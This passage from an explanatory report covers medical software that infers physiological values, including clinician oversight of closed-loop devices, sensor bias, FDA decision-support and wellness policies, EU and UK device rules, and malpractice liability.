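For training, FDA suggests simulations in which users experience complacency and failed alarms. Labels should explain how the device works, the conditions under which the manufacturer tested it, what triggers a fallback and what the user must do. If a label tells users to recognize an unsafe situation and step in, FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. This standard is hard to meet for sensor bias, because the user may see no sign of it.

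### Setting targets, supervising and taking over

With a closed-loop device, the clinician decides whether the patient is suitable, sets the target, supervises and takes over if necessary. In type 1 diabetes, this can free specialists from routine dose adjustments so they can focus on education, illness, pregnancy and technical failures. In intensive care, a nurse who has to raise norepinephrine three times in an hour knows that the patient is getting worse, but a pump can make the same changes unnoticed while blood pressure stays at 65 mmHg. The FDA warns that deterioration may go unseen in this way and recommends that the screen show current and past doses as well as the controlled value.

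How much to automate depends partly on who can exercise control. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked 19 data scientists and 61 intensive care clinicians about four levels of automation, from AI that brings no benefit to AI that works without human input. Both groups favored full automation for monitoring patient data. For prescribing treatment, about 90% of the data scientists wanted AI only to assist a human who is always needed. A closed-loop device both monitors the patient and prescribes treatment, and it needs no human approval for doses within set limits.

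Bienefeld and colleagues concluded that clinicians must be able to interpret, predict and control a system if they are to be accountable for it. If this is impossible and the system is less reliable than a human, they advise using less automation or moving accountability away from the users. If the system is at least as reliable, they would consider full automation. Their survey records opinions rather than patient outcomes, but it identifies a real problem with nominal supervision, because a nurse who is formally in charge of a pump but cannot tell when it is wrong adds little safety.

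Taking over from the device is harder than deciding each dose from the start, because the clinician has to catch up under pressure. FDA recommends that the screen show how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and why the mode changed. Bienefeld and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France 447 to show how difficult supervisory control can be. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. A clinician who takes over after a sensor fault may likewise have to treat the patient while the unreliable number is still on the screen.

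### What a supervisor can see and what a second sensor adds

A supervisor watching an automatic oxygen device sees the displayed saturation and the flow. With a target of 94%, several quite different situations produce nearly the same picture:

| What is happening | Displayed saturation | Oxygen flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor has read 3 points high from the start | Steady at 94% | Steady |
| Patient is improving | Steady at 94% | Falls |
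| Sensor is drifting upward | Steady at 94% | Falls |
| Patient is getting worse | Steady at 94% | Rises |
| Sensor is drifting downward | Steady at 94% | Rises |

The supervisor can learn more from the oxygen flow than from the saturation reading, but cannot tell from the flow whether the patient or the sensor has changed. Upward sensor drift is especially misleading because the flow gradually falls, as it would if the patient were recovering. A fixed bias causes no change in the flow over time. The supervisor can still examine the patient, but a saturation of 91% instead of 94% rarely has visible signs.

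An independent second sensor can reveal the disagreement, because the controller does not hold that sensor's reading at the target. If the first oximeter reads 3 points high and the second is accurate, the screens show 94% and 91%. The staff then know that something is wrong, but not which sensor is right. In SAVE-O2 AI, the second oximeter, which was the hospital's own, also kept the patient connected to central monitoring, because the device sounded alarms only in the patient's room.

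Ordinary differences between sensors limit what a second oximeter can catch. Assuming again that each brand's bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, an alarm for differences above 3 points would go off in 29% of patients. It would catch only about half of the patients whose controlling oximeter reads exactly 3 points high, because in the rest the second oximeter also reads high. If skin pigment raises both readings equally, comparing them won't reveal that error. Using different brands helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

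A blood sample is a much better check because it does not rely on light passing through the skin. If the sample's measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, flagging any difference of more than 2 points from the average oximeter reading would catch about 98% of 3-point errors. The finger-prick meter that Olsen and colleagues want hospitals to keep provides a similar check for glucose. A hospital could take an arterial sample soon after starting automatic oxygen and, if the blood shows 91% while the display shows 94%, raise the target to 97%. It would need to recheck the correction with another sample later, because a sensor's bias can change with the saturation, the circulation in the finger or the position of the clip.

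## When inferring a value makes software a regulated device

A hospital can use a blood sample to catch a bad estimate once the software is in use. In the United States, whether anyone outside the company examined the software before then depends largely on whether it is a medical device. Federal law defines a device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A company must show FDA its evidence before selling a device like the IDO2 index. If the software is not a device, the company decides how much to test it, and FDA may never see the results.

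### Four criteria for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The agency's current reading of that exclusion is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. Software must meet all four of these criteria to count as non-device decision support:

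- Signals: it does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements from the body.
- Information: it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- Recommendations: it supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
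- Independent review: it lets the professional examine the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A company normally applies the criteria to its own product, but it can ask FDA for a determination. It may depart from the guidance if its approach still satisfies the statute. The table shows the likely result for three products.

| | Blood pressure estimated from a finger sensor's waveform | Fluid options based on a daily blood panel | Sepsis alarm based on the patient's record |
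|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Information | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Recommendations | Probably fails | Meets | Fails |
| Independent review | Depends on the use | Meets, with enough disclosure | Fails |
| Result | Device | Not a device | Device |

The waveform estimator is the easiest case to classify, because FDA counts any software that analyzes an ECG waveform as failing the signals criterion, even if it only detects the heart rate. A program that infers potassium from an ECG is therefore a device, no matter how openly the company explains how it works. The same goes for software that infers values from images. Fractional flow reserve shows how much a narrowed artery limits blood flow to the heart, and cardiologists usually measure it with a pressure wire inside the artery. FDA lists software that approximates it from CT scans as a device.

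The second product interprets a hospital patient's basic metabolic panel, a common set of blood tests, and suggests several intravenous fluids. FDA gives this as an example of software that is not a device, provided it also meets the independent-review criterion. The sepsis alarm may use the same blood results, but it is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

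The law can treat an inferred value differently once someone stores it. FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if people use them in line with the device's labeling. So cleared software could infer potassium from an ECG and write the number into the patient's record, where a second program could read it without analyzing any signal itself. If the first product's label calls its output adjunctive, a second program that treats the number like a laboratory result is arguably not following that labeling, though the second program's developer may see only a number in a field marked "potassium".

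### Why one glucose result is information and many are a pattern

FDA interprets "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a system that acquires signals. A continuous glucose sensor produces repeated readings from an electrical or optical signal, so its readings form a pattern. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples show roughly where it separates them.

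| What the software analyzes | How FDA treats the data |
|---|---|
| One laboratory glucose result | Information |
| A basic metabolic panel each day | Information |
| Daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure from a wearable | Apparently information |
| Several troponin tests over 24 hours | Pattern |
| Hourly oximeter and heart rate readings from the record | Pattern |
| Glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes | Pattern |
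| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Pattern |

The wearable entry is an inference, because FDA does not list the signals criterion among those the software fails. FDA calls the software a device because it predicts hospital admission for heart failure.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of data differently. A doctor can compare one glucose result with a familiar threshold. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 288 results a day, and the doctor has to rely on software to interpret the trend, which carries much of their meaning. The troponin example fits this explanation less well, because a doctor could easily read three or four measurements of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. However, the software in FDA's example uses the rise and fall of those measurements to estimate the size of a heart attack, which none of the tests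 measured.

The distinction depends on the type of data, not on how likely the output is to be wrong. It can also depend on how often a hospital records the data. If nurses record oxygen saturation every hour in intensive care and every eight hours on an ordinary ward, the same program may count as analyzing a pattern in intensive care but not on the ward.

### Why urgent software fails independent review

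FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because urgency makes the delay from checking more harmful. Even a sensible clinician therefore checks less, and more of the software's errors reach the patient. This makes testing the software beforehand more important.

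The reverse assumption, that a professional with enough time and information will exercise their own judgment, is weaker. FDA relies on it when it leaves software for less urgent decisions unregulated. But the medical students Lyell and colleagues tested could open a drug reference with one click, and they still did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts.

FDA also leaves more software unregulated under the current guidance than under the previous version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, that the 2022 version treated any risk score for a specific disease as a device. FDA still holds that software with a single specific output fails the recommendations criterion. But if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules,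 a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software legally remains a device, and FDA can reverse the policy without Congress.

One of FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency will not apply its device rules to this program unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. At a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that the 24-hour version leaves too little time for review, but that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails for that reason. They also said that neither an alert nor use in intensive care automatically makes software a device.

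Gonzalez and Newberger complain that nobody can tell which time frame is long enough for a forecast not to need review. A company with a kidney injury score could be fairly confident that a six-hour forecast needs review and a 90-day forecast does not. It would have to guess about a 48-hour forecast, and it has a commercial reason to guess that no review is needed.

### Missing inputs and a possible way around review

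To support independent review, FDA recommends that the software show the professional when input data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In its example of a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, the output indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. The guidance does not mention imputation, so a program could report that a patient has no lactate result and still use an imputed value of 1.8 mmol/L in its calculation.

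Consider a hypothetical program that runs once a day on forty laboratory results, imputes the missing ones and shows a doctor the patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 90 days. The company could argue that it needs no review, as follows:

1. The program uses separate laboratory results, not signals or patterns.
2. Laboratory results are medical information, and imputation is just one step in analyzing them.
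3. A single risk score is clinically appropriate, so FDA will not enforce the device rules on that account.
4. The doctor has plenty of time, and the company describes its method in plain language and lists the missing results.

FDA would have two good replies. First, an imputed lactate is not a test result, and the agency expects medical information to have a well-understood meaning and support from accepted sources. Second, a doctor who knows only that the lactate is missing cannot properly review the score. Suppose the program computes risk with a logistic regression in which each extra 1 mmol/L of lactate adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A patient with an imputed lactate of 1.8 mmol/L has a displayed risk of 12%. If the true lactate is 4.0 mmol/L, the risk should be 29%. The doctor would need to see the imputed value and how much the result depends on it to judge the score.

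The company's argument might fail if FDA examined the product, but the company does not have to submit it. None of FDA's examples covers a value inferred from separate laboratory results, so a company could conclude in good faith that its software is not a device. The government can regulate excluded software as a device if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but it must first give notice and invite comments. It would need evidence of harm to do so, but makers of non-device software do not have to report adverse events.

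This gap could well cover a program that ranks hundreds of patients each morning for further tests. A patient whose imputed results look normal may drop down the list without anyone consciously deciding to move them. The gap does not cover software that analyzes monitor signals, sounds urgent alarms or advises patients directly.

### The adjunctive classes

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, which requires the most demanding review, but the company can ask FDA to place it in a lower class. If FDA agrees, it sets special controls, meaning requirements specific to that type. Later companies can reach the market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Two class II types are especially relevant to inferred values.

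The first classification, 21 CFR 870.2210, followed Edwards Lifesciences' request for the Hypotension Prediction Index. FDA granted the request in March 2018 and published the classification in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022). The second, 21 CFR 870.2220, followed Fifth Eye's request for software that detects unstable circulation. FDA granted that request in March 2021 and published the classification in *Classification of the Adjunctive Hemodynamic Indicator With Decision Point* (2022).

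| | Predictive indicator (870.2210) | Indicator with decision point (870.2220) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicts future cardiovascular status or events | Identifies and monitors a condition and notifies staff |
| Clinical test | How the output correlates with the predicted event or status | Comparison with an acceptable reference method |
| Risk from users | Misinterpretation or overreliance | Misinterpretation |
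| Limit on use | Adjunctive, and "not intended to independently direct therapy" | Adjunctive |

The rules for both types require companies to validate the software on independent data and justify how they selected their patients or samples. Companies must also report sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. These requirements are useful, and they don't apply to non-device software. But neither rule requires a comparison with a simpler method, so an index could satisfy the first rule without predicting hypotension any better than the blood pressure already on the screen.

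For the predictive indicator, FDA lists delayed or incorrect treatment from overreliance as a risk to health, to be mitigated by usability assessment and labeling. But the regulation's usability requirement mentions only the risk that users misinterpret the output. An anesthesiologist may understand that a score of 90 means a high chance of hypotension and still trust the score too much. A usability test that asks participants what the score means would not detect this overreliance. A test that gives them some wrong scores and observes what they do, as in the simulation at Imperial College London, might detect it, but the regulation does not require one.

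The label must tell users that the output is adjunctive to other vital signs and patient information. In practice, this means a clinician should look for other evidence before treating. An anesthesiologist using the Hypotension Prediction Index can look at the actual blood pressure and at what the surgeon is doing. Finding other evidence is harder for a doctor looking at an inferred venous saturation, because many of the other numbers on the screen are inputs to the estimate. If the oximeter reads too high, both its reading and the estimate may look reassuring. For an independent check, the doctor would have to examine the patient or take blood.

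The label also does not settle how much weight a doctor may give the number. Suppose a doctor is undecided about giving fluid, sees a high index and gives it. The doctor gave fluid because of the index, although the index did not direct treatment independently. The wording allows this, as one would expect, since an index that never changed a decision would be useless. The label describes how the manufacturer intends clinicians to use the product. It does not prohibit a doctor from treating on the number alone, though a court might take the label into account.

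Under US law, clinicians are thus expected to use their own judgment whether software is exempt or adjunctive. With an adjunctive device, they at least have the manufacturer's test results to inform that judgment.

### WHOOP and the wellness policy

The most public dispute about an inferred value concerns Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of the fitness wristband sold by the Boston company WHOOP. It shows wearers an estimated systolic and diastolic pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff. The software then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, variation between heartbeats and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP says it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

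WHOOP considered its blood pressure estimate a wellness feature, which the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA disagreed in its July 14 *Warning Letter* (2025). It argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that WHOOP's disclaimers could not change what the product was designed to do. Some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

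FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the person would have no other reason to seek treatment and could eventually have a stroke or heart failure. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (August 2025).

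On January 6, 2026, FDA replaced its 2019 wellness policy with *General Wellness* (2026), which lets products with non-invasive sensors "estimate, infer, or output" blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without review if the output is solely for wellness. According to the conditions Gonzalez and Newberger quote, the product must not be intended to diagnose or treat disease, replace an authorized device, or prompt specific clinical action. It also must not use technology that would be unsafe without specific controls, or show values that mimic clinical ones unless the manufacturer or someone else has validated them.

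Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes this as a departure from the agency's 2025 position. FDA closed the case in June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), FDA told WHOOP that it does not intend to enforce the device rules for the modified feature, and that this decision applies to no other product. MedTech Dive reports that WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the feature's dial, and PhoneArena reports that the company was dropping labels that called a reading normal or elevated. WHOOP described its changes as "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

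If so, the estimate's accuracy has not changed, and the harm that FDA described in 2025 can still happen. The agency changed its view of what the product is for and how much risk to accept. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* points out that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

### Arguments for and against the looser policy

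Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, gives the best legal argument for the change. The wellness exclusion Congress created would mean very little if any quantity that doctors use in diagnosis made a product a device. A bathroom scale would then be a device, because weight is associated with obesity. Karow also thinks that someone who sees a worrying estimate will probably get a proper test.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the policy makes things fairer. Large companies have long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors, while smaller companies that asked FDA about similar products were told that those products were devices. *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) quotes one physician who sees no need for the federal government to regulate fitness trackers and another who thinks the policy mostly formalizes existing practice.

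Critics can cite the account of falsely low readings in FDA's original letter, which FDA did not dispute in its closeout letter. Despite the argument about scales, Karow notes that WHOOP sold the estimate in its most expensive subscription alongside features that FDA had cleared, which lent it medical credibility. Gonzalez and Newberger wonder whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and point out that it made these changes without seeking public comment. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports that two papers in *JAMA* also suggested that low-risk consumer products may need more scrutiny. Competitors may now see less reason to seek the kind of clearance that Aktiia and Apple obtained in 2025 for blood pressure or hypertension features.

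The comparison with bathroom scales is stronger as a legal argument than as an argument about risk. A scale measures weight, and its owner can easily check it against another scale. A blood pressure estimate calibrated once with a cuff may stay too close to the starting value. Suppose a man calibrates at a systolic pressure of 125, and his true pressure later rises to 150. If the estimate shrank toward the starting value as in the earlier blood pressure example, with a correlation of 0.7, it would show about 137 on average. WHOOP's model may be considerably more accurate, but the wearer has no FDA review to consult.

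The validation condition is also weak because the quoted text sets no limit on error. A company could sincerely offer as validation a figure like the 97% that Ramesh and colleagues' glucose network scored, even though that network was useless.

Some of the restrictions could make a good estimate less helpful. A product may suggest that the user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or include clinical thresholds. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) adds that the policy does not specifically address AI-enabled products, such as software that interprets a wearable's data.

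On balance, the policy is easier to defend for trends than for absolute values. If every reading is 10 points too low, the error does little harm to a wearer who learns that their estimate tends to rise after poor sleep, but it may seriously harm one who takes 128 over 80 as proof that they do not have hypertension. A doctor whose patient brings in months of such readings should treat them as a reason to measure blood pressure with a cuff, even when they look normal.

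### Updating a model after clearance

FDA clears a particular version of a product, but developers often want to retrain learned models. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA can approve the plan along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission. FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

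A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a blood pressure network, the manufacturer might propose to retrain it once a year on data from additional hospitals. It could commit to releasing a new version under the plan only if the error on patients outside the training data is no larger than before, both overall and for each skin tone. Extending the network from adults to newborns would normally need a new submission.

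This is a sensible compromise, since otherwise a company might leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. But a manufacturer that tries twenty retrained versions on the same test patients and releases the best one will overstate that version's accuracy, so the plan should limit how often the manufacturer may reuse the same patients.

A predetermined change control plan covers only changes to the model, so it does not help if a hospital's new testing policy makes the model less accurate. Companies whose software is not a device can retrain it whenever they like without telling the FDA.

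### European device classes

In the European Union, software is generally a device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or prediction, and it does more than store, transmit or look up data. The EU has no direct equivalent of the four US criteria. The software's class depends mostly on Rule 11 in Annex VIII. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It is in IIb instead if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger.

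| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure estimated from a finger sensor in intensive care | Device | Class IIb |
| Fluid options based on a daily blood panel | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis | At least class IIa |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Class IIb or III |
| 90-day risk score with imputed laboratory values | May escape review | At least class IIa |

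For devices in class IIa or higher, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a national authority) must assess the manufacturer before the manufacturer can sell the product. The model that imputes laboratory values would therefore need outside review in Europe. The boundary between the upper classes is less clear. Read literally, Rule 11 could put much intensive care software in class III, because almost any wrong decision in intensive care might cause a death. A separate rule puts closed-loop devices in class III.

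Some software on sale in the EU has not been through this process, because older EU law let manufacturers certify much of their software themselves as class I. A 2023 amendment allows many of these products to stay on the market until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer applied for certification in time and does not significantly change the design or purpose. A European hospital could therefore still be using inferred values from software that no outside body has assessed.

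In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device regulation, partly by relaxing Rule 11 so that more software would fall into lower classes. The proposal cannot change a product's class until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### The AI Act's duties on manufacturers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Most learned models that infer values for clinical use would meet this test.

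Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design the system for human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This goes further than FDA's adjunctive label because it applies to the product's design. But awareness is a modest goal, since neither warnings nor training reliably kept the students and physicians in the earlier experiments from following wrong output. A manufacturer could do more for oversight by marking imputed values and old inputs on the screen.

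Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys the system must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if necessary. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

These duties suit inferred values because they fall on the organization that decides how many nurses work at night and how often staff take blood. "Support" could reasonably include access to a reference measurement. If a hospital tells a doctor to oversee an inferred venous saturation but makes it impractical to get a blood sample, it has arguably not given the doctor the means to oversee that value. The duty on input data would also give the hospital a reason to recheck a model after changing its testing policy.

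None of this applies yet to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that could delay the duties until as late as August 2, 2028. The device proposal of December 2025 would remove medical devices from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. A hospital drafting a long-term purchase contract would do well to include the Article 26 duties now, since they are good practice under any of these timetables.

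### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the older EU directives and have no counterpart to Rule 11. Much decision-support software therefore remains in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products and register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA has said it intends to move riskier software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor how their devices perform in use and to report serious incidents.

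The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The MHRA has instead run a program, AI Airlock, in which it works with companies to find out how existing rules apply to their AI products. In 2025 it also set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Great Britain accepts many devices that meet EU rules, while Northern Ireland applies the EU device regulation itself. A hospital in Belfast that buys a new record-based risk score can therefore expect a notified body to have assessed it, but a hospital in London may have only the manufacturer's own assurance that it meets the rules.

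## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

A patient harmed by a wrong value usually has to sue for compensation, even if a regulator approved the software. In a hypothetical case, a woman is in intensive care after surgery, and her monitor estimates her mean arterial pressure from a finger sensor. For two hours it shows 68 mmHg while her true pressure is 55, so nobody raises her norepinephrine, and her kidneys fail. She could sue her doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, and each claim has different obstacles.

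No court seems to have held anyone liable for a physiological value that a machine-learning model inferred wrongly. The closest cases concern glucose sensors, and the best-known of them ended before anyone had to prove what the sensor got wrong. An injured patient's lawyer would therefore find little direct help in reported judgments and would have to argue mostly from general negligence and product liability law.

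### Proving that the error caused the injury

The patient first has to prove that the inferred blood pressure was wrong. The monitor's record shows 68, so she needs a measurement from about the same time, such as an arm-cuff reading. If nobody took one, she may be unable to prove the error.

She must then show that the low pressure probably caused her kidney failure, which in most courts means a chance above 50%. Suppose 7% of similar patients suffer kidney failure even with good care, and two hours at 55 mmHg raises the risk to 12%. Of every 12 patients whose kidneys fail after such an error, 7 would have lost them anyway. The chance that the error caused her injury is 5/12, or 42%, so she loses. In general, if r₀ is the risk with proper care and r₁ the risk after the error, the chance is

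(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The probability that an error caused a patient's injury is above one half only if the error more than doubled her risk. Evidence about her own case can change that probability, and some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. But an error that adds a little risk for many patients, as oximeter errors probably do, can injure many of them without giving any of them a winnable claim.

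### The doctor

A doctor is negligent if they give less care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have given in the same circumstances. US courts rely mostly on expert witnesses to establish what that care is. In England, a doctor can usually defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have made it, as long as it stands up to logical analysis.

Neither test makes a doctor liable merely because the number was wrong. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if the burden of taking a precaution is less than the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. This is essentially the earlier rule for when to check a value. A cuff reading takes about a minute, so the burden is small. If the woman was alert and producing urine, an expert could still testify that most doctors would have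 accepted 68. If she was confused and her urine had stopped, hardly any would have accepted it, and failing to use the cuff would be hard to defend. An adjunctive label would help her case because it warned the doctor that the number needed support, but a court would normally treat the label as evidence of what proper care requires, not as a binding rule.

Rejecting a value is also risky. If the monitor had correctly shown 55 and the doctor had dismissed it as a sensor fault, the stored reading would be the patient's best evidence. In Medical Economics (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke advises doctors, for now, to use AI to confirm their judgment, not replace it. This is hard when the screen shows only an inferred pressure, because the doctor has nothing for it to confirm until someone measures the pressure.

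Medical boards can discipline a doctor whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It expects doctors to be able to explain why they followed or rejected the output. Its policies do not bind individual boards. They also fit a doctor who opens a diagnostic program better than one whose hospital has replaced its old monitors with ones that use AI, because that doctor did not really choose to use it.

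### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the US, a jury often decides whether a doctor was careless, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) surveyed 2,000 US adults online. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was then harmed.

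When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. This may partly reflect a preference for standard care, since a doctor who rejected the advice also gave nonstandard care. The more informative result is that doctors who rejected a recommendation for nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, gained little protection by doing so. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to discourage the use of such tools and may even encourage it.

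*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. The 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some learned that an AI system had missed it too, some that the AI had found it, and some read a version without AI.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
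|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection from liability, and the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. An AI that disagreed clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. But mock jurors were more lenient if they knew how often the AI was wrong. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

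A doctor who ignores an IDO2 alert before a child's heart stops could therefore face a jury impressed that the software had given a warning. In the earlier example, only about one alert in five was correct, and a defense lawyer would want the jury to hear that figure. If juries don't hear it, doctors may treat every alert to protect themselves and give some children drugs they don't need.

How a doctor uses the software can also affect whether jurors blame the doctor. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of mock jurors published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the case they considered, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly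 75% of the jurors blamed the radiologist if they had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it once on their own and again with the AI's result, even though the mistake and the injury were the same.

When software infers a blood pressure, a cuff measurement would be the closest equivalent to an independent first reading. A bedside doctor learns nothing new by looking at the inferred value of 68 a second time, so the scan studies may overstate how easily that doctor can show diligence.

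The percentages are poor forecasts of verdicts, since real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages may still affect behavior, because lawyers consider a jury's likely reaction when they settle. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that expected liability influences hospitals and developers as well as doctors.

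### The hospital

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. If an employed nurse or doctor was careless, the patient can sue the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. But many US doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may not be liable for their negligence unless it presented them to patients as its own staff.

Many states also recognize duties that the hospital itself owes to patients. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed duties to maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee care and enforce adequate policies. A lawyer could apply these to the finger sensor at several points:

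- Selection: the hospital bought the monitor without asking how accurate it was in patients with low pressure, or whether the test patients were separate from the training patients.
- Configuration: it left the alarm at 65 mmHg, a limit suited to a catheter, although the estimates drift toward the average.
- Monitoring: it stored cuff readings alongside the estimates for months and never compared them.
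- Training: it did not teach nurses when to distrust the number.

The monitoring claim could well be the strongest, because no manufacturer had this hospital's data. It also gives hospitals a reason not to audit their monitors, since a plaintiff may use the audit records against them, although state laws protect some quality reviews from disclosure. But a hospital that doesn't audit must explain why it never looked. If an audit finds a fault and the hospital fixes it promptly, the records should help its defense.

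Strict liability, which requires a defect but no carelessness, usually applies to sellers of products. Courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, so a patient suing one would have to prove negligence. A purchase contract may require the hospital to reimburse the manufacturer for claims, or the reverse. This can determine who finally pays, but it doesn't take away the patient's right to sue either one.

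Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act also bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or a similar characteristic as an input. The rule also requires them to try to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

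The duty to search plainly covers a formula that adjusts a kidney estimate for race. But an oximeter does not take race as an input, so a hospital could search conscientiously and never list the device with the best-documented racial bias. The rule's general ban on discrimination through such tools might still apply, especially if a hospital kept buying one oximeter model knowing that it missed far more cases in patients with dark skin. Patients would probably struggle to win damages over an unintended disparity, so enforcement depends mostly on the federal government.

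### The manufacturer

The woman could argue that her monitor's design is defective. *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc*, a 2024 decision by Judge Hayes in a California federal court, sets out the state's two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks. According to the decision, California does not allow strict liability for the design of prescription devices, so she would have to prove negligent design there. That again means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution.

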